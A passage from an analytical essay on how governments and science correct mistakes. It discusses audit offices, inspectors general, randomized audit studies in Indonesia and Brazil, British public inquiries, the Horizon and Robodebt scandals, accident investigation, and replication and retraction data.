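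Disputes over methods are even harder to score. INDEC's price index still uses weights from 2004–05. In early 2026 the government postponed a replacement, and the head of the office, Marco Lavagna, then left. Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026) describes how President Javier Milei again disputed the official figures on economic activity in September. Ámbito's *INDEC* reports that his spokesman agreed that the methods needed updating but ruled out a change because an election year was approaching. Changing a method just before an election looks suspicious, but keeping an outdated one can too. Setting a timetable for changes years in advance would remove some of the doubt.

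A government can also avoid having to falsify a figure by not collecting it. Martinez cites research showing that democracies publish more economic data than autocracies. Missing data may be an even greater problem for noticing moral mistakes than economic ones. Outsiders can use satellites and shop websites to help check growth and inflation, but they have no similar way to check deaths in prison if the state doesn't count them or won't publish the number.

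Even the best outside checks depend on someone the government can't control. The US government ran the satellites that Martinez used to test other countries' figures, and Cavallo collected Argentine prices online from a university in Massachusetts, where Argentina could not fine him. A world government that controlled the satellites, websites and statistics offices could falsify all their figures so that they agreed.

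## Audit offices and inspectors general

Auditors check whether officials are stealing, which honest government statistics don't reveal. If a village reports spending $9,000 on a road that needed only $7,000 of labour and materials, national accounts can record the full $9,000, while auditors look for the missing $2,000.

### Who auditors answer to

A supreme audit institution is the national body that checks how a government spends public money. In the United States this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. An inspector general does similar work inside a single department or agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), 70 US federal bodies have one. Inspectors general report to both their agency head and Congress. The agency head usually cannot block an audit, and may comment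 on the inspector general's regular reports to Congress but may not change them.

The head of GAO and the inspectors general differ mainly in who can dismiss them. The head of GAO serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress. The president appoints 35 of the inspectors general with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them. Agency heads appoint the other 35 and can usually dismiss them too, so many inspectors general depend on the person whose agency they examine. A few have more protection. The Postal Service's inspector general, for example, can be removed only if at least seven of the nine postal governors and three outside regulators agree that there is good cause.

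Audits fall into three main types. In a hospital programme, a financial audit would check whether the accounts were accurate, a compliance audit whether officials followed the law when awarding contracts, and a performance audit whether patients received better care at a reasonable cost. Inspectors general also investigate individuals. For example, the inspector general for veterans' affairs audited waiting times across a regional network of hospitals, and separately investigated staff at one hospital for allegedly manipulating waiting times to meet targets.

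### One audit from request to follow-up

In 2026 GAO audited the committee that investigates complaints against inspectors general themselves. The committee belongs to a council that coordinates their work.

GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), an audit requested by members of Congress, examined how the committee handled complaints between October 2020 and March 2025. The committee received 16,245 complaints, reviewed 460 cases and completed 15 investigation reports, or fewer than one report per 1,000 complaints. Many complaints may have been trivial or outside the committee's powers, so the low rate does not prove failure. More worryingly, GAO found that the committee's final reports sometimes did not reflect the conclusions of the office that had investigated.

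GAO published its findings in May 2026 and called for stronger oversight and clearer policies. In July the House Oversight Committee (2026) gave the council until the 15th to list everything it had done in response, and warned that the council might lose the job of investigating inspectors general. Moving that job to a better investigator could correct the problem, but abolishing the job would leave inspectors general with less scrutiny. Recording only whether Congress acted on the audit would not distinguish between these outcomes.

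### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

Audits are among the few mistake-correcting institutions whose effects researchers have tested in randomized experiments. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that government auditors would definitely come. The other 325 kept the usual audit chance of about 4%.

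Olken assigned audits at random to whole subdistricts, because officials might behave better if they heard that auditors were coming to a neighbouring village. To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each road and estimated how much material the builders had used. Other researchers asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate of each road's cost with what the village said it had spent. Some sand blows away or sinks into the ground even without theft, so his team also built four short test roads to measure these losses.

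On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points, or about $700 on a typical project.

The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, when auditors had visited only one village in each audited subdistrict. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from officials expecting an audit. A count of the thefts auditors discovered would have missed this benefit, and might even have fallen as audits became more effective.

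Prosecutions of village officials were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, and the village could lose future funding. Even in villages that were certain of an audit, almost 20% of spending was missing, perhaps because the auditors mostly found procedural faults, which could not prove theft. Officials who expected an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some of them replaced one form of corruption with another.

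Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Villagers considered it rude to attend a meeting uninvited, and the village head normally decided whom to invite. Handing out hundreds of extra invitations raised attendance by about 40% but had no statistically significant effect on total missing spending. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to check, but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because village leaders could otherwise direct the forms to their supporters.

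### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing their use of federal money. It published the results and sent them to the media. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, 2008) used the lottery to study voters by comparing mayors whose audit results came out before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt mayors whose results came out afterwards.

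When auditors had found two cases of corruption, publishing the findings before the election reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The reduction was about 11 points in places with a local radio station. This fits the evidence that Indian state governments responded more to disasters where more people read newspapers. Radio also helped mayors whose audits found no corruption.

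Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, studied whether audits in Brazil reduced later corruption. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* reports that their sample included 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so the lottery had picked some places more than once. Because chance decided which places had already been audited, the researchers could compare the corruption auditors found there with what they found in places audited for the first time. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. For example, a 10% chance of legal action would rise to 12%.

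Brazil's 8% reduction is much smaller than Indonesia's 8 percentage points, which cut missing spending from about 28% to about 20%, or by more than a quarter. But the Brazilian figure is the lasting effect of an earlier audit, while Indonesian officials knew that another audit was coming.

Avis and colleagues attributed most of the fall in corruption to a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as legal punishment. They separated the possible causes using a model of how politicians make decisions, so their conclusion relies on that model as well as the lottery. It is compatible with the earlier study, because voters can remove a corrupt mayor while fear of the courts restrains later mayors, including those who cannot run again.

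In both countries, central government auditors checked local officials. Indonesia's auditors reported to the president, and Brazil's belonged to the federal executive, so neither agency was its country's supreme audit institution. The experiments are good evidence that a government can use audits to control its subordinates. They provide much less evidence on whether auditors can make the government itself correct a mistake, which would be very hard to test by lottery because each country has only one national government.

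### Audits and the aims of policy

Performance auditors check, among other things, whether a programme achieves what it was funded to achieve (Partnership for Public Service, *Oversight diminished*, 2026). They don't usually assess whether that aim was right. In Britain, the National Audit Act 1983 gives the head of the National Audit Office no power to question the merits of a department's policy objectives. This limit is sensible because unelected auditors could otherwise override decisions that voters had elected politicians to make.

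The limit matters a great deal for moral mistakes. In the 1850s, US marshals enforced a law that returned escaped people to slavery. A careful auditor could have discovered that marshals were overcharging the government, or recommended a cheaper way to transport their captives, but acting on either would have made a terrible policy more efficient.

Auditors sometimes uncover facts that help other people challenge a policy. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general reported that interrogators had used unauthorised methods on prisoners and that the effectiveness of the interrogation programme was hard to measure. These findings were relevant to whether the programme should exist. But the government kept most of the report secret until 2009, so the public could not use it before then.

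### Measuring independence

The main international standard for audit offices is the Mexico Declaration, a set of eight principles that the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) adopted in 2007.

| Principle | Example of a breach |
|---|---|
| A legal framework that works in practice | The government ignores the audit law |
| Secure tenure and legal immunity for the head | The president dismisses the chief auditor after a critical report |
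| A broad mandate and freedom to choose audits | The law exempts the army |
| Full access to information | A ministry withholds its contracts |
| A right and duty to report | Auditors may report only to the president |
| Control over the content, timing and publication of reports | Ministers delay a report until after an election |
| Effective follow-up | Nobody checks whether ministries fixed the problem |
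| Enough money and staff, and control over both | The finance ministry cuts the audit office's budget |

The World Bank scores countries against an older INTOSAI standard, the Lima Declaration of 1977. The Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions* (2023) covers 120 countries and finds that audit offices often lack control over their staff and finances. Of the 118 countries in the 2021 edition, only 22 (19%) fully met the criteria for control over staffing, according to the OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions*. In most of the 118, the audit office also needed a central government budget authority to approve its funding.

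The World Bank reports that countries with more independent audit offices tend to have less corruption and better financial management. This doesn't show that independence reduces corruption, because honest governments have less reason to fear independent auditors and may be more willing to allow them.

The Open Budget Survey, run by the International Budget Partnership, asks researchers in each country about budgets and budget oversight, including whether the legislature or courts must consent before the government can remove the head of the audit office. It also asks whether the government publishes what it has done about audit findings. The first question measures a legal protection, which may be weak if the president's party controls the legislature. The second comes closer to measuring correction, although a government can publish a long list of actions that change nothing.

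Governments can also pressure auditors without breaking or changing any law. The OECD's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) examines these informal threats. Audit offices have to deal with the executive, because ministries must carry out their recommendations. But people interviewed for the OECD's *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions* linked serious risks to the executive's involvement in matters that should be free of political influence.

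### Counting the recommendations that governments carry out

A more direct measure of correction is the share of an auditor's recommendations that the government carries out. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) calculates this share four years after making the recommendations, because many changes take time. The share has usually been between 70% and just over 80%. GAO staff decide whether an agency has done enough, which is more reliable than asking the agency.

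Auditors can raise the share of their recommendations that agencies carry out by recommending easier things. Suppose agencies carry out 95% of easy recommendations, such as updating a manual, but only 40% of hard ones, such as closing a failing programme. If an office made 60 easy recommendations and 40 hard ones, agencies would be expected to carry out 57 + 16 = 73 of them. If it made 90 easy ones and 10 hard ones instead, the total would rise to about 90, but the number of hard problems fixed would fall from 16 to 4.

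Auditors could reduce this problem by rating the importance of each recommendation before they know how the agency will respond, and publishing a separate success rate for the important ones. GAO already identifies some recommendations as priorities. Auditors could also weight recommendations by how much money they would save. The law requires most inspectors general to report the potential savings from recommendations that agencies have not carried out. But auditors have a reason to estimate these savings generously, and a measure based on money would give little weight to a recommendation that prevented deaths in prison.

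The share of audit recommendations that are carried out, however high, does not measure deterrence. Indonesian officials stole less because they expected an audit, but that reduction would not count as a recommendation carried out.

### The dismissal of US inspectors general

On 24 January 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". The law allowed him to remove them only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason. In 2022, Congress had strengthened the requirement to give reasons.

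Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, in a case described in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled against reinstating them, although she wrote, as quoted by CBS News, "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious." She reasoned that the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, and that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm.

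The notice period was supposed to give Congress time to object. But the law doesn't require Congress's approval, and the court let the president's decision stand even though he had skipped the notice. A good indicator of auditors' independence would therefore record whether a court can promptly reverse an unlawful dismissal.

Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for the stage when they could ask her to decide the remaining claims without a trial.

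The pressure on inspectors general continued after the dismissals. In October 2025 the administration cut off funding for their council, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. Legis1 reports that the cut forced a public website of audit reports offline and that the funding returned in November. In NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, 11 current and former staff members accused some of the new inspectors general of promoting the president and his appointees in ways that violated their offices' independence. The offices at the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, among others, had no Senate-confirmed head.

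The Partnership for Public Service found that 11 of the 13 inspectors general in Cabinet departments had lost their jobs. By May 2026 the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the average office issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than it typically had in 2020–2024.

The staff losses may not explain all of the decline. A government shutdown took up 43 of the 182 days in that half-year. An office that closed throughout the shutdown and otherwise worked at its usual pace would produce about 24% fewer reports even with no staff losses. But the three offices that lost the most staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, which the shutdown cannot easily explain.

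| Department | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

A count of reports also can't show whether auditors have started avoiding subjects that would embarrass the president. Researchers could test this by comparing the topics and findings of reports from before and after the dismissals, and by checking whether GAO found serious problems that an inspector general missed.

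Congress has mostly declined to cut the offices' funding, despite repeated requests from the administration. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*, reports that a group of the council's former leaders recommended reforms to the council in September 2026. By November, Lerner (2026), in *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*, described inspectors general as caught between the executive's priorities and their legal independence. Congress could try to limit the reasons a president may dismiss them, though the courts might not allow it. It could also give more of their work to GAO, whose head the president cannot dismiss. But GAO's staff work outside the departments, so they might find it harder to get documents and to hear from employees who know what is going wrong.

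## Public inquiries and accident investigations

Public inquiries usually begin after a disaster or scandal, whereas auditors check public spending whether or not anyone has complained. A minister usually appoints someone to find out what went wrong and how to stop it happening again.

### How a British inquiry works

Most British inquiries now take place under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, which lets a minister set one up when events have caused, or could cause, public concern. The minister chooses the chair, usually a current or former judge, and sets the terms of reference, which list the questions to investigate. This gives the government some control over an investigation that may concern its own conduct. Ministers can also end an inquiry early, but according to *Public inquiries*, a guide from the British think tank the Institute for Government, no minister has done so.

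The chair can order people to testify and hand over documents, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime. But an inquiry cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. It can find that a manager hid a safety report, for example, but only a court can convict the manager or award damages. According to the official notes to the Act, inquiries exist to establish facts and prevent a recurrence.

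An inquiry normally ends when its chair delivers the final report, and ministers then decide what to do. *Written evidence from Dr Emma Ireton*, by a specialist in inquiry law, notes that the recommendations are not binding. The government has no statutory duty to respond or to explain why it rejects a recommendation, although by convention it replies within about six months. An inquiry therefore has strong powers to uncover and publicize a mistake, but no power to correct it.

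### Whether inquiries change anything

In 2017 the Institute for Government's *Government must act on public inquiry recommendations* reported that Britain had held 68 inquiries since 1990, at a cost of £639 million. Parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of them. The institute's newer guide counts 3,175 recommendations from 54 inquiries between 1990 and 2024, and puts the cost of completed inquiries at £1.5 billion or more in 2024 prices. The later count covers more years but fewer inquiries, so the two must use different definitions.

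The average cost of a public inquiry rose from £8.2 million between 2005 and 2014 to £69.4 million in the following ten years, according to *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025). Inquiries since 1990 have taken just over three years on average, but statutory inquiries that finished in the five years to February 2025 took nearly five. Britain had five prime ministers during the seven-year inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire. The ministers who receive a report are therefore often not the ones who asked for it, and may care less about it.

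The government set up the Thirlwall Inquiry after the nurse Lucy Letby was convicted of murdering babies. According to McKee and colleagues, it reviewed 29 earlier inquiries and found that only 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, about a fifth, had led to action. Its lawyers relied on public information, so they could have missed changes that hospitals didn't publicize.

The health department and NHS England rated their own progress on earlier inquiries' recommendations for the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024). One of these recommendations came from a 2001 inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol, which wanted a regulator to oversee health service managers, as one does doctors. The two bodies rated it "superseded", but also noted that the new government had promised to regulate managers and was still exploring how. The recommendation therefore no longer counted as unfinished, even though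 managers still had no such regulator after 23 years. The two bodies also stressed that their ratings did not measure whether the changes worked.

A low adoption rate is not always a sign of failure. According to another document from the Thirlwall Inquiry, most recommendations to the health system come without a cost estimate, and some contradict earlier ones. As with auditors' recommendations, one important change can matter more than dozens of small ones. The Bichard Inquiry of 2004, for example, took eight months and led to a new system of criminal record checks.

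In 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that failing to implement accepted recommendations was inexcusable. UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024) describes evidence that acting on the Bristol report might have prevented some later deaths at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire. Witnesses also told the committee that the Grenfell fire might not have happened if the government had acted on the inquest into an earlier fire at Lakanal House. Nobody can know whether acting would have prevented these deaths, but both warnings were about dangers very similar to those that later killed people.

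In 2014 a House of Lords committee made 33 recommendations for improving inquiries, and the government told Parliament that it agreed with most of them (Hansard 2014). Ten years later, the Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee repeated 26 of them, one in modified form. In the Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025), the government accepted many of the committee's proposals but would not commit to legislation. It left Parliament to decide on the main proposal, a parliamentary committee to monitor recommendations.

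Oversight has improved somewhat since. The Cabinet Office now publishes dashboards that track recommendations from several inquiries, including Grenfell and Horizon, and a House of Commons committee has taken on scrutiny of inquiries and their results (Local Government Lawyer's *Select committee to scrutinise public inquiries and implementation of their findings*). Bereaved families built their own tracker for the COVID-19 inquiry. In September 2026 they rated 11 of its first 36 recommendations as on track, 13 as making moderate progress and six as making little, while the government had rejected the other six (Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*). Both the families, who want change, and the government, which wants credit for it, have a stake in the ratings, so independent inspectors could usefully start with the recommendations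 they rate differently.

### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

From 1999, the British Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people of crimes such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself was the prosecutor in about 700 of these cases.

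People detected the error early. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, was disputing shortfalls by 2000. In 2003 an IT expert who examined the system for a court case concluded that parts of it were defective. The Post Office settled that case and kept prosecuting other people. Many subpostmasters who called its helpline heard that nobody else was having problems, so they didn't know there was a pattern to report.

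The signal was blocked mainly at the third step, when it should have reached people with the power to act. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Ministers treated complaints as a matter for the Post Office's managers, even though the government owned the company. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office largely stopped using Horizon data to prosecute people, but did not disclose the warning to people appealing against their convictions until 2020.

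A lawsuit by 555 people finally forced the Post Office to admit, in a December 2019 settlement, that it had got things wrong. Days later, a High Court judge ruled that the original Horizon system had not been reliable. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament overturned hundreds more in May 2024, a few months after a television drama caused public outrage.

The government announced an inquiry only in 2020, after the lawsuit had exposed the error. McKee and colleagues quote the minister responsible as wanting a non-statutory inquiry, without powers to compel witnesses, because it would be faster. A year later, the government gave the inquiry those powers. The inquiry was due to report in 2022 but did not publish the first volume of its final report until July 2025.

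### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government claimed that it had overpaid benefits to hundreds of thousands of people. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The government often divided the annual figure by 26, as if people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly receives $500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If that income would have reduced her benefit to $50, the scheme would bill her $450 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $5,850, when she owed nothing.

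In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that using averages to establish debts would be unlawful without new legislation, but the government went ahead without it. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, and the government did not appeal, although an appeal could have led to a public ruling that applied to everyone. In 2018 a law firm advised the government that the method was unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft.

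The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and conceded in court that month that one woman's debt was unlawful. The following May it promised to refund A$721 million. A new government, elected in 2022, set up a royal commission that year, Australia's most powerful type of inquiry, which reported in July 2023. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, but rejected the commission's closing suggestion to end a freedom-of-information exemption for cabinet documents.

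In both countries, an institution could settle or drop a case it might lose and keep using the same method against everyone else. People who won got relief, but their wins did little to warn others. Researchers could look for this by counting how often a public body drops or settles similar cases without changing the practice that caused them.

### Investigating accidents without blame

The US National Transportation Safety Board is a permanent body that investigates accidents without waiting for a minister to set up an inquiry. It has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the department's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. It determines the probable cause of an accident, not who is legally at fault, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

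British inquiries cannot determine liability, but the facts they uncover can help prosecutors and people seeking compensation. Witnesses therefore have reason to bring lawyers and say as little as possible. Legal staff accounted for 36% of costs in a sample of inquiries that Britain's National Audit Office examined.

Aviation also protects people who report problems before an accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running a confidential reporting system for the FAA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty,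 but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Britain's proposed Hillsborough Law would instead require officials to tell the truth about public tragedies, and those who deliberately withhold information could face criminal charges. The House of Commons passed it unanimously in July 2026, according to Lawless (2026), *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*. The approaches suit different problems. A pilot who misread a chart may need protection to speak, but protecting officials who knowingly hid evidence in the Horizon case would have been unjust to the people they helped convict.

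The NTSB cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the transportation secretary must respond to those addressed to the department within 90 days. The board publishes the replies and rates whether they are acceptable. A recommendation that the FAA has ignored for ten years therefore stays publicly listed as open. In Britain, a public inquiry would usually have closed by the time its recommendations had been ignored for that long.

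Other countries have used permanent investigators for more than transport. McKee and colleagues describe three investigations into COVID-19 that the Dutch Safety Board carried out between June 2020 and October 2023. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry will not finish until 2027 at the earliest, but its scope is much wider, and many bereaved families wanted a full public account as well as lessons for the next pandemic.

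### Why aviation learns quickly

People in aviation have many chances to learn from accidents because airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, crashes are almost impossible to hide, and many aircraft share the same design. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first, investigators could compare the two flights, and regulators around the world grounded the model within days.

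If a type of near miss happens 100 times a month and a new procedure halves the rate, the improvement will probably be obvious within a month. But if a disaster happens on average once every 20 years, there is a 37% chance that none will happen in the next 20 years even if nothing changes. Halving the risk raises that chance to 61%, so 20 years without a disaster would be only weak evidence that a reform had worked.

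Frequently collected data do not help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found records of planes and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data but had not recognised the danger. It acted quickly after the crash, restricting part of the helicopter route within days of the NTSB's March recommendation to close it.

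Moral mistakes do not produce near misses that everyone recognises. A British minister can set up a statutory inquiry only over something that has caused, or could cause, public concern, and a practice that nearly everyone accepts may cause none. England punished sex between men for centuries. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a detailed argument against doing so in about 1785 but never published it. An official committee recommended a partial repeal in 1957, and Parliament passed one for England and Wales in 1967. No accident had shown that the law was wrong, and the men it harmed risked prison if they identified themselves.

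### Measuring the delay

One possible indicator is the time from the first credible warning to an official admission. Another is the time from that admission, or from an investigator's report, to a remedy.

| Case | Early credible warning | Official admission | Delay | Major remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillsborough stadium disaster | August 1989: a judge's report blames police failures | September 2012: the prime minister apologises | 23 years | April 2016: an inquest jury finds unlawful killing |
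| Horizon | November 2003: an expert finds defects | December 2019: the Post Office admits it got things wrong | 16 years | May 2024: a law overturns hundreds of convictions |
| Robodebt | Late 2014: lawyers advise that the method is unlawful | November 2019: the government concedes in court | 5 years | July 2020: refunds begin |

Choosing the date from which to measure a delay involves judgment. The Horizon delay would be 19 years if counted from Bates's first disputes, but six if counted from the barrister's advice. A workable rule would be to count from the earliest written warning that the responsible body received from someone with relevant expertise. This would still favour secretive governments, because researchers often learn about early warnings only when an inquiry publishes them. Without the royal commission, Robodebt's delay might have seemed to start in 2017.

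The time from report to remedy is easier to measure, since reports have a publication date, but the result depends on what counts as a remedy. An expert panel for the Health and Social Care Committee was concerned about patient safety recommendations that the government had accepted nine or more years earlier but still not fully carried out. If acceptance had counted as the remedy, the government would have appeared to respond quickly.

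The average delay between making a mistake and admitting it can also make a country look worse when it admits old mistakes. Suppose a country makes ten serious mistakes in 2000, then admits five of them in 2005 and the other five in 2040. In 2030 its average delay will appear to be five years, because the mistakes it hasn't admitted aren't counted. In 2040 the average will rise to 22.5 years.

Researchers could avoid this by starting with warnings instead of scandals. They could take a random sample of critical tribunal rulings and ombudsman reports from one year, then check what share the government acted on or publicly rebutted within five years. The sample would include warnings that governments are still ignoring, as well as warnings that turned out to be wrong, for which a good rebuttal is the right response. But it would miss mistakes that nobody reported, so a country where people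 were afraid to complain might have very few warnings to sample and an excellent record of answering them.

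## Replication, retraction and how science corrects itself

Public inquiries investigate a few failures after the harm is done, but science is supposed to correct itself all the time, because researchers can repeat each other's work and journals can retract (formally withdraw) bad papers. Ratings of academic freedom estimate whether scholars are free to look for errors, and data on replication and retraction help to show whether they find any and whether anyone acts on them.

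In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued that science does not correct itself automatically. He distinguished six things that can happen to a published finding.

| | A later test gets it right | A later test gets it wrong | Nobody tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding is true | Confirmed | Wrongly rejected | True but unconfirmed |
| The finding is false | Corrected | The error gains false support | The error goes unchallenged |

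Only one of the six is the correction of an error. Ioannidis suspected that in many areas of psychology, most of the evidence in circulation might consist of errors that had been falsely supported or never challenged.

### Large replication projects

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Dolan (2026) notes in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* that psychology's problems got wide attention after that, but that newer results suggest other social sciences have them too.

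Those results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It involved 865 researchers and sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes three kinds of check.

| Check | What researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
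| Reproducibility | Repeated the original analysis on the original data (143 papers) | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness | Had at least five analysts per paper analyse the same data in their own way (100 papers) | 74% of analyses led to the original conclusion, 24% to no clear effect and 2% to the opposite one |
| Replicability | Tested the same claims on new data (164 papers) | 49% succeeded |

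Data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers, so outsiders would struggle to check most of the rest. Researchers precisely reproduced the results of 77% of papers when authors had shared both data and code, compared with 11% when the dataset had to be rebuilt from public sources.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, found that the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so it explained about 1% of the variation in the outcome instead of about 6%. The success rate was 49% when success meant a statistically significant effect in the original direction, but it ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success.

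SCORE also tested whether people could predict which claims would replicate. The best forecasts from two groups of human judges were right 76% and 78% of the time, although automated methods did not work consistently. Researchers can therefore often recognise a weak finding before anyone repeats the study. In terms of the five steps, some errors that people could have noticed survive because nobody speaks up or acts.

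### Why a failed replication is not a refutation

A replication can miss a real effect by chance, especially if the effect is smaller than the original study suggested. The median replication in SCORE had a sample of 545. A study of that size would almost always detect a true correlation of 0.25, but would miss one of 0.10 about 35% of the time.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true. If a replication would detect a true effect 90% of the time and wrongly find an effect 5% of the time when there is none, a failed replication should lower the reader's estimate to about 14%. If the replication would detect a true effect only half the time, a failure should lower the estimate only to about 44%.

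The new study may also differ from the old one in a way that affects the result. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the two versions might give different results.

*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalyzed the SCORE data and found that one original study and one replication often contained too little information for a definite conclusion. Combining each pair and correcting for possible bias in the original gave evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of cases, depending on the method. But the combined estimates were much closer to the small effects in the replications than to those in the original studies.

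A successful replication doesn't prove a claim, because both studies may use the same faulty measure. A higher replication rate isn't always better either, since a field could get close to 100% by testing only ideas that everyone already believed.

### Retractions

Retractions are a more direct sign of correction because a journal has to act. Earlier studies found between 2 and 8 retractions per 10,000 papers, but according to *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025), the annual rate passed 20 per 10,000 in 2022. Publishers sometimes retract papers in large batches, so one company can greatly affect the world total. In 2023, publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers, over 8,000 of them from Hindawi. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) reports that Springer Nature retracted 2,923 papers in 2024.

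Like other counts of reported errors, the retraction rate is ambiguous. A rate of 0.2% could mean that 0.4% of papers are bad and journals catch half of them, or that 4% are bad and journals catch one in 20. The Scientist's *Rising Retraction Rates* quotes Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, as saying that fraud has become easier to find because more papers are online and tools for comparing images and text have improved. Taylor's *Retraction Watch Launches Its Database of Papers* reports that the journal Science had already concluded in 2018 that the rise in retractions might reflect more policing.

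Checking papers that nobody has complained about helps to show whether a low retraction rate reflects few bad papers or weak enforcement. In 2016 the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues published a study of the images in 20,621 biomedical papers. They found problems in 3.8% of the papers, and at least half of these looked deliberate. That is about 190 suspicious papers per 10,000, far more than journals were retracting, so low retraction rates mostly reflected weak enforcement.

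Journals can also be slow to retract papers. Palmer's *Retractions Occurring More Quickly* describes a 2013 study that found the average delay between publication and retraction fell from about 50 months for older papers to 24 months for those published after 2002. But the later figure leaves out recent papers that journals had yet to retract. The Lancet took 12 years to fully retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism.

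A retraction doesn't stop people from relying on a paper. Jodi Schneider and colleagues (2020) followed citations of a clinical trial that a journal had retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 later citations they could examine, 107 didn't mention the retraction. Manusights, a commercial site, found that 7.1% of papers published in 2025 in a selected group of journals cited retracted work. It did not check whether the work was retracted before the citing paper was submitted, so some of those authors could not have known.

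### When a leading scientist dies

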